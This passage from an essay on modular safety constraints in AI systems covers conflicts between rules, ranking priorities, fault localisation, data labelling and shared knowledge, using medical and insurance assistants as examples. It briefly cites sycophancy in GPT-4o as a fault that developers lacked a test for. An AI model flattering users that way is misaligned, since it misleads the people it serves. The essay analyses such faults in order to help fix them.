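The third situation is harder. The decision module may respect the patient's wish, and he may come to harm. An engineer who inspects the privacy rule and the other two will find nothing wrong with them. The fault is that nothing specifies whether reporting or the patient's wishes take priority. Even if each rule had its own adapter or its own part of the weights, she could test every rule separately and still miss this fault.

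She could rank reporting above patients' wishes. But another patient might mention a passing thought of self-harm, with no plan, and ask the assistant to keep it private. If the assistant treats every such remark as a foreseeable risk, it must report him under the new ranking. So the rule for conflicts has to depend on how serious the danger is, and a learned component has to estimate that from the conversation. A wrong estimate can cause a violation even when every written rule and ranking is right.

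The number of possible conflicts also grows faster than the number of constraints. Four constraints form six pairs, while 64 form 2,016. A fixed ranking would order every pair, but it couldn't handle cases where the right order depends on the circumstances.

Defenders of separation can reply that it doesn't create these conflicts. A single network also has to resolve the conflict between reporting and silence, and nobody can read the rule it uses. In Jahn and colleagues' design, the adviser can see that no ranking covered the case. She can add one and rerun earlier cases to see which decisions change.

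The design also helps an engineer locate the fault by checking whether the harmful action was on the list of permitted types. If it was, the fault lies in how the moral module produced the list. If it wasn't, the decision module selected the action anyway and the guard failed to block it. A misread message can also produce a wrong list, but the moral module can report the facts it inferred as well as the rules it applied, so the engineer can check whether it identified the danger.

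This reply works best for written rules. When constraints are stored in reserved parts of the weights or as learned faces of a polytope, an engineer can't read which one takes priority and would have to infer it from the system's behaviour.

### Labels and shared knowledge

Separation also requires someone to decide in advance how to sort the training data. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier for hazardous biology that catches 98% of the relevant texts, but more than half of what it flags is harmless. With masking, a developer can leave doubtful texts unlabelled and rely on absorption. Campbell and colleagues used an existing harm detector to label about 86,000 training examples, so their adapters inherit the detector's criteria for social bias. The polytope needs only safe and unsafe labels, but its faces then don't match named constraints.

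Developers have to reserve part of the weights before training, when they may not know which fault they will need to repair. OpenAI could hardly have reserved weights for sycophancy in GPT-4o when it had no test for it. Adapters and outside modules avoid this problem because developers can add them after discovering a fault.

Knowledge that several constraints need is harder to place. To protect a customer's address, the insurance assistant has to recognise an address and judge who is asking for it. It needs the same knowledge to detect fraud and to answer the customer herself. If that knowledge is stored in the privacy part, a change there can also affect fraud detection and ordinary service. If every part has its own copy, the engineer has to correct a mistake in each copy and may miss one.

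Developers could instead share the knowledge and separate only the decisions. Campbell and colleagues' adapters come close to this, since they all build on the same original model. An engineer can then change how the assistant responds to a stranger without changing its stored information about addresses. But if the original model misclassifies the false courier as a real one, every adapter starts with that error. Correcting it in the original model would change the weights the adapters were trained with, so the engineer would have to test all the adapters again and perhaps retrain them.
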